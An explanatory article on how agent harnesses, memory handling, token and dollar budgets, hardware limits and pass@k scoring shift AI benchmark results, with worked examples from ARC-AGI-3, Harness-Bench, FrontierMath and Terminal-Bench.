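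Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose per solved task. That ratio is hard to believe. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose solved 24 of the 50 tasks and used 28,142 tokens per solved task, or about 13,500 per attempt. Attempts averaged 18 turns, which leaves 750 tokens a turn, hardly enough for the instructions and history that a harness normally resends at every step. Vats and Golev took Goose's totals from a different log field than the one they used for the other two harnesses, whose totals include cached input. They consider the ratio robust to this difference, but Goose's field may leave out most of the repeated input. In Harness-Bench, OpenCode used only about a third more tokens per task than Goose, averaging 331,000 to Goose's 249,000.

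Liu and Han's cost figures are more believable and still show large differences. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per attempt as OpenCode without solving detectably more tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, however, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest. A light harness isn't always cheaper to run. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three harnesses because the model took 141 steps in it, against 104 in Claude Code, and each step resent a longer history.

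### Why the estimates disagree

Studies disagree partly because of how they summarise their results. The gap between the best and worst of several harnesses grows with the number of harnesses, even if they are all equally good. Among seven identical setups, the best run beats the worst by 2.7 standard deviations on average. If Harness-Bench has the same share of borderline tasks as SWE-bench Verified, the standard deviation of one run on its 274 tasks is about 2 points, and luck alone would produce a range of about 5.5 points. For several models, the observed range was no larger than that. But luck does not explain all the differences between harnesses in Harness-Bench, since one harness, Nanobot, came last with six of the ten models.

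The same correction helps when comparing the effect of the harness with that of the model. Liu and Han cite Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark on which scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness fixed. Twelve scores would usually span a wider range than five even if the underlying variation were the same. Dividing each range by the range expected, in standard deviations, for that number of scores gives a standard deviation of about 2 points between harnesses and 5 between models, so the choice of model still mattered about two and a half times as much as the choice of harness.

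Luck also affects comparisons of which tasks a model solves in each harness. *Pairing Matters* (2026) tested three small coding models in six harnesses. One of them, Qwen3-Coder, solved 79 tasks in at least one harness but only 5 in all six. Six runs in the same harness could also have little overlap, because a task that a model solves half the time has only a 1 in 64 chance of being solved in all six. Without reruns, the small overlap is therefore weak evidence that the harness determines which tasks a model can solve.

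The way a harness is connected to a benchmark can also produce large estimates. On Claw-SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark, *Doc2Harness* (2026) reports that the choice of harness shifted scores by 27.4 points, almost as much as the choice of model, which shifted them by 29.4. But Liu and Han point out that one of the harnesses scored 19.1% with minimal software connecting it to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full version. That 54-point difference is about twice the reported range across harnesses. A public harness that works well may therefore score low because of how the evaluator connected it.

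Liu and Han's tests suggest that the differences in their study were small because a strong model can work with whatever tools it has. Claude Opus 5 solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, and removing either the file-editing tools or the command line changed its result by no more than one task. It is less likely that the differences were small because mature coding tools have converged on the same design. Scores were close even between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, which differ in nearly every respect, and *When Agents Fail* reports a 32-point difference between MiniMax's coding scores in OpenCode and Codex CLI, which are both mature tools.

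Specialisation explains some of the differences, but specialising a harness for a task seems to help more than specialising it for a model. HAL's task-specific harnesses mostly beat its generalist one, at least with the models of 2025. Arjmandi found no average advantage for the developers' own harnesses, and when Liu and Han tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, it solved 21 with DeepSeek's own harness and between 19 and 23 with the three others. More elaborate harnesses are not necessarily better. *Beyond the Model* (2026), a study of software engineering agents, attributes the gains from a good harness mainly to the way it regulates how the agent explores and acts in a codebase, and less to extra components or tokens.

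A model can also become specialised for a harness. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained further on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points in another, while the original models' scores varied far less. Laboratories may train their models in their own harnesses, so a public harness could put those models at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to the quality of either. Arjmandi's results show no such disadvantage on average for Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, but the intervals are wide enough to include one of several points.

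The type of task matters more clearly. Liu and Han tried DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 400 spreadsheet tasks and found that no two harnesses differed by more than 2 points, again with 90% intervals. On 150 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next. The gaps were tens of points on LOCA-Bench, which differs from these benchmarks in its long-context demands. How a harness manages the history may not matter until the context window fills. Lewis changed how one harness shortened old tool results in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), and with a very small context window the number of tasks solved rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. Arjmandi reports that the same change did almost nothing with a large window.

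An average score can also hide effects that depend on the type of task. Liu and Han cite an analysis by Srinivasan in which the choice of agent alone explained less than 3% of the variance in outcomes, while the match between particular agents and tasks explained 7 to 23%. If results generally follow this pattern, two harnesses can have almost equal totals on a mixed benchmark and still differ noticeably on one kind of task, as Arjmandi's may have.

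Model strength is the explanation with the most direct support. In Harness-Bench, the scores of models with higher averages varied less between harnesses (rank correlation −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B). Epoch AI likewise considers the harness most important for weaker models. In Liu and Han's study, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 hard tasks in every run, whichever harness it used. It solved over 93% of the larger set in all three harnesses, but scores that high leave little room for a difference. These results suggest that the double-digit gaps on coding benchmarks from 2025 may overstate how much changing the harness would move a current frontier model's score on the same tasks.

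This pattern is weaker when only fully completed tasks count. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score in Harness-Bench, and that score varied by only 6.6 points across harnesses. But the share of tasks it fully completed ranged from 23.0% in Claude Code to 32.1% in Hermes, another open-source agent. For GLM-5.3, that share varied by 13.5 points. A strong model may often complete most of a task whichever harness it runs in, but the harness can still affect whether it completes the rest.

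Yao and colleagues also tested the gain from matching harnesses to models. They chose the best harness for each model on some of the tasks and measured the result on the rest, which largely removes the advantage of a lucky run. Compared with using one good harness for every model, this raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 points but changed the average score by at most 0.14 points in either direction. A single good harness already avoids the worst pairings, such as Qwen in Goose. The remaining differences in how well models and harnesses fit together in Harness-Bench seem too small, or too dependent on luck, to improve the average score on new tasks.

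## How do a harness's memory settings change a score?

On LOCA-Bench, whose tasks build up long histories, one model scored more than 70 points higher in one harness than in another. The harnesses differed in their prompts and tools as well as in how they handled old messages, so it's unclear which difference caused the gap. In 2026, OpenAI and ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, each tested an OpenAI model on that benchmark in two harnesses that differed mainly in what the model could remember. These experiments came closer to isolating the effect of memory.

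### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the controls and the goal by acting and watching how the grid changes. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine its rules into harder puzzles. According to *Schema* (2026), a study of agents that learn the rules of unfamiliar environments, 25 of the games are public, with 183 levels between them. ARC Prize withholds the other 110. It tests commercial models on 55 of these, called the semi-private set because the models' providers necessarily receive the games during a test. It reserves the remaining 55 for a competition.

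The score, relative human action efficiency, compares the number of actions the agent took with a human baseline. If the baseline for a level is h actions and the agent took a, its score for that level is

S = min(1, (h/a)²)

As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline keeps 25% of the credit. One that takes ten times as many keeps 1%, and one that beats the baseline gets no bonus. According to *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, The Decoder's news report on the March 2026 launch, the action count includes only actions that change the game, so a model can think for any length of time without losing points.

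A game's score is a weighted average over its levels. *Transforming Integer Grids* describes the weights as triangular: 1 for the first level, 2 for the second and so on. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21, so an agent that never gets past the first level can score at most 1/21, or 4.8%. This is one reason scores on the benchmark can stay near zero for a long time and then rise steeply.

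In March, The Decoder reported that the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, but in September ARC Prize described it as the median among the players who completed the level. If the second-best player needed 20 actions and the median player 30, an agent that took 40 would score 25% against the first baseline and 56% against the second. ARC Prize has the data to recalculate old scores, since its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* presents a controlled study of 458 people, but a score copied from an early article may use the stricter baseline.

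### What the model sees at its hundredth action

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness handled the model's memory in July. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning but kept the grids, the moves and any brief notes in the model's visible replies. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages, a method OpenAI calls rolling truncation.

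A grid has 4,096 cells. If the harness sends the whole grid after every action and uses one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold at most 42 grids. At the hundredth action, the model would receive nothing from before about the fifty-eighth.

Suppose that at its tenth action the model steps on a yellow square and a distant door opens. Its private reasoning contains the conclusion that yellow squares open doors and a plan to return to this one after fetching a key. Its visible reply contains only the move and a short note, "door opened". By the hundredth action, the model has the key. Two harness settings, one for private reasoning and one for old messages, determine what information about the yellow square is still in its context.

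| Private reasoning | Old messages | What the model sees at action 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded | Dropped | At most 42 recent grids, with moves and notes. The yellow square is gone unless a later note mentions it. |
| Retained | Dropped | Recent grids and moves, with the reasoning behind each. The plan survives only if the model restated it recently. |
| Discarded | Compacted | A summary of the early game, then recent grids, moves and notes. The summary can mention the square and the door, but the plan was never in the record. |
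| Retained | Compacted | A summary that can include both the rule and the plan, then recent grids, moves and reasoning. |

The official harness used the first combination and OpenAI's own harness used the last. The two settings also affect each other. Retained reasoning takes up space, so a harness that keeps it and drops old messages will drop them sooner. Compaction frees that space but may lose details.

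When a harness discards the model's reasoning but keeps its recent actions, the context shows, for example, that the model moved left five actions ago but not why. The model then has to interpret the game again before every move, which takes many more tokens than continuing with an existing plan.

### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, scored 7.8% on the semi-private set. This puzzled OpenAI, because the model had finished much longer games, including Pokémon FireRed. After reading some of the model's attempts, OpenAI rebuilt the harness on its Responses API, the newer of two interfaces through which outside programs can call its models. To carry over the model's earlier reasoning, a harness using this interface only has to pass the identifier of the previous response. OpenAI also replaced truncation with compaction.

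On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's, where it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48%. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI gives no error bars, but luck alone is unlikely to explain the 25-point gap. For a given average, a score between 0 and 1 varies most between runs when every game is all or nothing and has the same chance of success. Even then, the difference between two runs on 25 games would have a standard error of about 12 points, so the gap would be just over two standard errors. Real games differ in difficulty and give partial credit, so the true standard error is almost certainly smaller.

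It's harder to say how much retained reasoning and compaction each contributed, because OpenAI publishes only their combined result. OpenAI says that with its reasoning retained, the model thought less before each action and followed more coherent strategies. When compaction was then added, the model kept more of what it had learned over long runs and scored higher with fewer tokens. This implies that each change helped, but retained reasoning might account for 20 of the 25 points or for 5. The two changes might also help little separately and a great deal together, since a summary is more useful if it can include the reasoning. Finding out would require running the configurations in the two middle rows of the table as well.

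OpenAI also made a smaller change, setting the limit at 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters. OpenAI considers the two limits nearly equivalent, because grids make up most of the text and its models read each grid character as one token. But in ordinary prose a token usually covers several characters, so the new limit left more room for the reasoning that the harness now kept.

OpenAI also ran the experiment on the public games. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, a page on the benchmark's data, ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on those games as a valid measure of progress because developers can tune their systems to them. This is less of a problem for a comparison of two harnesses than for a score on its own, since the same model played the same games in both. But the experiment didn't show whether the gain would carry over to games that outsiders hadn't seen, and the result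 favoured OpenAI's own model.

### ARC Prize's test of GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize answered both doubts in September, when it tested OpenAI's next flagship model on the semi-private set. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction for long conversations. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it leaves code execution and other extra tools off by default, so the Provider Adapter differs mainly in memory. (ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run code.)

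ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter score | Provider Adapter cost | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
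| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The 62.7% and 99.9% scores come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap ranges from 36 to 80 points. Each figure is from a single run, but even under the worst-case assumption above, the smallest gap is more than five standard errors. The small differences within the Provider Adapter column mean much less. For example, the 1.3-point difference between "high" and "max" is smaller than the 1.8 points that one game is worth.

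With memory, reasoning effort had almost no effect on the score. The best and worst effort levels were 45 points apart in the Standard harness but 3 points apart in the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with its effort set to "none" in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at "max" in the Standard harness by 34 points. Part of this is a ceiling effect, since scores close to 100% can't rise much further. On harder games, effort might matter in the Provider Adapter too.

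Better memory also made the runs cheaper. The Standard harness cost 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as the Provider Adapter at every effort level. Across the public and semi-private sets, Astra solved 167 of the 480 combinations of game and effort level (80 games at six levels) in both harnesses, and ARC Prize found that the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens on those 167. They are presumably the easier ones, so the saving on the rest could be quite different.

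In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with effort set to "none" but 17.5% at "low". A model should not do worse with a little thinking than with none, and the difference of nearly 18 points is at least about two standard errors. It could still be partly luck, because this comparison was chosen after looking at the whole table. ARC Prize does not explain the difference.

One possible explanation is that Astra reasoned in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps, when private reasoning was set to "none". At "low", it would reason briefly in private, and the harness would discard that reasoning. The costs fit this explanation, since "none" was the most expensive of the six Standard runs and "low" cost about a quarter less. Anyone could test it on the public games by comparing the length of Astra's notes at the two levels, because ARC Prize publishes replays of the runs.

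The "none" row also comes closest to isolating the effect of one of the two memory settings, compaction. If Astra produced no private reasoning at that level, there was none to retain, so most of the 61.5 points gained with the Provider Adapter would have to come from how the harness handled old messages. This suggests that compaction matters a great deal but doesn't establish it, because ARC Prize doesn't say exactly what "none" switches off or at what length the Standard harness now drops messages. A run with compaction alone, at an ordinary effort level, would be much stronger evidence.

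### How much memory should a test allow?

ARC Prize and OpenAI now agree that memory settings greatly affect the score, but they disagree about which settings a benchmark should use.

ARC Prize wants a minimal interface that is the same for every provider, so that differences in scores reflect differences between models. In its view, the Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to choose what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed under those conditions.

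This position came from a concern about harnesses that contain their developers' own solutions. In tests with Duke University that The Decoder described in March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness hand-built for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The first score was little evidence that the model could learn a new game.

OpenAI replies that its models depend on the discarded reasoning. It trains them to reason in private messages that stay in the conversation, and to continue from a summary when the conversation gets too long. ChatGPT and Codex run them the same way. A harness without these features therefore tests the model under conditions that were absent from its training and that users of those products won't encounter. OpenAI recommends comparing models using evaluations run with its settings.

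Chollet accepted much of this in July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, but considered general-purpose settings fair if they were available to all users and not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but thought it acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. The results for Astra support his distinction. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about the games, and unlike the hand-built harness for Opus 4.6, they worked on games the public had never seen.

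ARC Prize's principles also give OpenAI's argument some support. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize aims to use the same procedure for every test-taker, human or AI. The human test-takers had no scratch pad, but they could remember why they had made earlier moves. The Standard harness gives the model a place for notes but removes its memory of its own thoughts. The Provider Adapter therefore seems a better way to measure whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game about as efficiently as a person.

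OpenAI's recommendation for comparing models is harder to accept. The recommended settings suit OpenAI's models, and another provider's memory features may work differently. If each model runs with its own provider's features, the test compares the models combined with those features, so a higher score could come from better summaries rather than a better model.

ARC Prize publishes the code for both harnesses, but it cannot read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. OpenAI controls that part of the memory and could change how it works without any change to ARC Prize's code. An outsider who re-ran the same code a few months later might therefore be testing a different setup.

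ARC Prize has decided to report both results, each with a label. The Provider Adapter result shows that Astra can solve these games when it has its provider's memory features. The Standard result is better for comparing models, as long as the shared interface treated them alike.

### Did the neutral interface treat providers alike?

In one clear case, the original system prompt worked much worse for two providers' models than for the others, although all received the same prompt. It only implied that the harness would keep notes from the visible reply, which were a model's main way to carry ideas forward. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others, did not "think out loud" in their replies. They returned only an action, such as "ACTION1", and so left themselves no notes.

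On 1 June, ARC Prize announced a new prompt that explicitly stated that the context would carry over. It did not re-test the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, which are presumably among those six. OpenAI cites GPT-5.5's score alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. If GPT-5.5 ran with the old prompt, some of the difference between those two scores may come from the prompt rather than the newer model.

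Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.16% a few days before OpenAI published its experiment, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Decoder reports that the dispute in July was over whether ARC Prize had called GPT-5.6 Sol through an older "OpenAI-style completions API", without features that Claude's interface already offered. OpenAI's account supports half of this complaint. The official harness did discard GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, and OpenAI advises developers against using its older Chat Completions interface.

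The other half depends on what Claude's interface retained during Opus 5's run, which neither The Decoder's report nor OpenAI's account specifies. If it kept Opus 5's reasoning between actions, Opus 5 had an advantage unrelated to how well it plays. If it discarded the reasoning, both models faced the same restriction, which leaves OpenAI with the weaker complaint that the restriction hurts its models more. In that case, Opus 5 might also have gained from better memory. The harness code and model configurations are public, so checking the version that ARC Prize used in July should settle the question.

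Even the headline claim that GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken Opus 5 relied on scores from different game sets and effort settings. OpenAI's 38.3% came from the public games, run at maximum effort, while Opus 5's 30.16% came from the official test, where ARC Prize had time to run it only at "high". ARC Prize described the public games as easier than the semi-private ones in June, but its current policy describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol, at least, scored higher on the public set (13.3%) than on the semi-private one (7.8%). Its score with better memory might therefore also have been lower on the semi-private set, and there is no corresponding score for Opus 5.

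Likewise, a rise in scores over time is evidence of a better model only if the harness stayed much the same. Between July and September, the best score in ARC Prize's provider-neutral harness rose from 30.16% to 62.7%. ARC Prize's September description of the Standard harness resembles OpenAI's July description of the official one, but it doesn't mention the 175,000-character limit. The harness's documentation, ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, refers readers to the code repository for current details, so anyone comparing the two scores would need to check which version of the code produced each. The budget may also have changed, since all twelve of Astra's runs cost more than the $10,000 ARC Prize's policy allows per run.

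Later scores from other providers don't yet show how much their models gain from those providers' own memory features. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that runs to late November 2026, lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 72.44% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The table doesn't name the harness behind each score, and according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, results may come from either the official harness or the Provider Adapter. The table also lists 99.95% for GPT-6, which matches its score with the Provider Adapter, and 7.78% for GPT-5.6, which comes from the official harness of July. Press reports, including TNW's launch coverage by its own admission, compared those two scores as if they came from the same test.

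The scores above 97% are close to Astra's in the Provider Adapter and well above its 62.7% in the Standard harness, so those models may also have used provider-designed memory. If they did, adding memory helps other companies' models as well as OpenAI's. But the scores could also come from newer models that write better notes in the Standard harness. In that case, the restriction that held back GPT-5.6 Sol no longer matters much for the strongest models. ARC Prize would need to publish both scores for each model, as it did for Astra, to show which explanation is right.

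## How do budgets, hardware and scoring rules change a score?

An outsider with the laboratory's harness code and memory settings can still get a different score by allowing fewer tokens, using a smaller computer or grading more strictly. Laboratories often leave these details out. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 61 sources of benchmark results, including laboratories' own reports and public leaderboards. Of these, 69% gave no token limit, 77% gave no time limit and 46% didn't state how many answers the agent could submit in a run.

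### Tokens

McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models in one simple harness with compaction. The models were released between May 2025 and March 2026. The limit was 5 to 30 million tokens per run, counting everything the model read and wrote. The table compares scores at these limits with scores at the limits other evaluators typically use.

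| Benchmark | Typical limit | Limit tested | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | about 6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | about 1 |
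| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | about 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench scores rose nearly as much as FrontierMath scores per tenfold increase in tokens. The total gain looks small because Terminal-Bench's typical token limit was already close to the one tested. The rate is rough because it comes from that narrow range, but all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain, because it comes from only 12 public problems, each worth 8.3 points, and the newer models may have seen them in training.

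The ± figures appear to show the spread between models, which is large partly because newer models gained more. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. Newer models also tended to score higher at the largest limit on every benchmark except HealthBench, which showed almost no trend. McFadyen and colleagues attribute the progress mainly to newer models solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, rather than to using fewer tokens. A low limit can therefore hide much of the difference between an old model and a new one.

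A run that fails because it reaches its token limit is a censored observation. The evaluator knows that the agent didn't solve the task within the limit, but not whether it would have solved it with more tokens. Suppose 40 of 100 runs succeed within 1 million tokens, 10 stop early with a wrong answer and 50 reach the limit. With a higher limit, the success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

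The range is much narrower if few runs reach the limit. When the agent learned after each answer whether it was correct, 13.2% of runs on Terminal-Bench ran out of tokens without success, so a higher limit could have added at most 13.2 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figure was 0.3%. Most failed runs there ended because the harness stopped the agent for repeatedly submitting equivalent answers.

The choice of limit can also determine which of two models comes out ahead. Suppose model A solves easy tasks quickly and then gets stuck, while model B explores for longer:

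| Token limit | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 30% |
| 3 million | 44% | 44% |
| 10 million | 46% | 58% |

If a laboratory reports that model B leads model A by 12 points at 10 million tokens, and an outsider finds A ahead by 10 points at 1 million, both can be right. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models often start solving tasks at smaller budgets too, so a low token limit is more likely to shrink the gap between successive generations of models than to reverse it.

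The same token limit doesn't necessarily give agents the same budget in two different harnesses. In Liu and Han's study, the instructions and tool descriptions that Claude Code sent with every step were about 20 times as long as mini-SWE-agent's. If all input counts towards the limit, that text alone would use up 1 million tokens after about 60 steps in Claude Code and 1,250 in mini-SWE-agent.

Limits on turns are hard to compare with limits on tokens. Evaluators usually allow between 50 and 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 50 turns use about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns use about 16 million, or about 34 times as many. Token use grows faster than the number of turns largely because an agent resends a longer history at each turn.

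### Money and attempts

How much work a dollar limit allows depends on the model's prices, which caused a problem in a recent mathematics benchmark. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. To solve one, an agent has to prove or disprove it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, which ends if the agent spends $300 or works for 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

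OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. Runs that should have stopped at $300 cost $545 to $572. With the extra money, Astra disproved a third conjecture for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded that result from the score.

Astra had a tool that reported how much money remained, but the tool showed about $140 left when the agent had really spent $300. Astra might have worked differently if it had known the true figure, and the evaluators could not correct for this. The same uncertainty applies whenever an evaluator uses runs with a limit of 10 million tokens to estimate the score at 1 million, because an agent that knows it has fewer tokens may hurry.

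Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different harness settings. Across all attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total, Astra solved five conjectures at least once.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
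| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All ten solutions to conjectures Nos. 74 and 126 cost less than $300, and every solution to the other three cost more. This suggests that the number of conjectures solved rose from two to five because more money was allowed per attempt. More attempts at $300 each might not have solved any others, although three or four attempts per conjecture are too few to rule out that they would have.

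Evaluators who make several attempts at each task often report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If c of n attempts at a task succeeded, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. For No. 548, n = 3 and c = 1, so pass@1 is 33%. There are three ways to choose two of the attempts, and one of those pairs contains no success, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/3, or 67%. The same calculation for No. 1 gives 50% and 83%.

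The benchmark's overall score is the average over all 68 conjectures, with unsolved ones counted as zero. Pass@1 is therefore (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.33 + 0.33)/68, or 4.7%, pass@2 is 6.1% and pass@3 is 7.4%. These figures only illustrate the method, since the attempts had different budgets and settings.

Readers can't calculate pass@k from an average pass@1 score alone. If an agent solves one task 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average pass@1 is 50% and its average pass@2 is (99% + 19%)/2, or 59%. Applying the formula for independent attempts to the 50% average would give 75%.

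Best-of-k is a stricter measure than pass@k. The agent makes k attempts, and a method that doesn't use the correct answers selects one to submit. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of success. Pass@3 is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. If the selection method picks a correct attempt 80% of the time when one exists, best-of-3 is 0.8 × 66%, or 53%. If it chooses at random, best-of-3 is 30%. For Lean proofs, the checker can identify a correct attempt, so best-of-k equals pass@k, but most tasks outside mathematics have no such checker.

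Evaluators sometimes calculate pass@k from runs in different harnesses. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard problems, one in OpenAI's web app and one in Epoch AI's own harness. The model solved six problems (13%) in each run and eight across both, which Epoch AI gives as a pass@2 of 17%. Two runs in either harness alone might not have reached that figure.

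A score can depend on how the agent may divide its token budget between attempts, which the stated total doesn't specify. McFadyen and colleagues found that, with 5 million tokens per question on Humanity's Last Exam, the models solved 41.7% of questions in one long attempt, but 60.6% at least once in ten attempts of 500,000 tokens each. On FrontierMath, ten short attempts did better than one long attempt only when the total budget was above about 9 million tokens. Even at 10 million, three of the newer models did better with one long attempt.

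An agent may also get several tries within one run. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the agent resubmit raised the share of solved questions by 9.3 percentage points without feedback, and by 25.2 points when the agent learned whether each answer was correct. In both cases, McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct. Without feedback, the agent may not know which of its answers is correct. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks.

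### Hardware and time

Coding agents install software and run programs, so their scores also depend on the computer they run on. Anthropic began an investigation when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard (*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, 2026). It found that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the computing environment, most of them unrelated to the model.

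Each agent worked in a container, an isolated environment that shares a machine with others. The software that manages containers reserves a guaranteed allocation of memory for each one and shuts it down if it exceeds a hard limit. If a task's specification calls for 2 GB and both settings are 2 GB, a program that briefly needs 2.1 GB ends the run. With a hard limit of 6 GB, the program could use spare memory on the machine and continue. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended figure, while the service behind the official leaderboard let containers exceed it temporarily.

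Anthropic then tested six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended figures to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Raising the limit to three times the recommended figure cut environment errors from 5.8% to 2.1%. The success rate hardly changed (p = 0.40), because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4 points, so the drop in errors can explain less than half of that gain. The extra memory also let the agent use methods that the limits had ruled out, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive tests.

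The success rate rose by 6 points between the strictest setting and no limit (p < 0.01), or about five of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues found a maximum difference of about the same size between identical runs on SWE-bench Verified. Most replications would probably differ less in their hardware than these two settings do. With up to three times the recommended resources, Anthropic's scores varied by just under 2 points. On 227 SWE-bench problems, each run ten times, increasing the memory fivefold added only 1.54 points.

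A memory limit can also favour one model over another. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to fit a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, which exhausts the memory under a strict limit before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory. Anthropic recommends that evaluators publish both memory settings and that readers be sceptical of leads under 3 points unless both evaluations used the same documented resources.

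Memory may also have affected Arjmandi's harness comparisons. Arjmandi raised the memory for some setups to 8 GB after agents ran out, but the machines running OpenAI's harness had less. The comparison between that harness and deepagents on GPT-5.5 therefore did not fully isolate the effect of the harness.

Infrastructure problems can change which tasks count. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. If an agent solved 334 of the 477, its reported score would be 70%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how it did on the missing 23.

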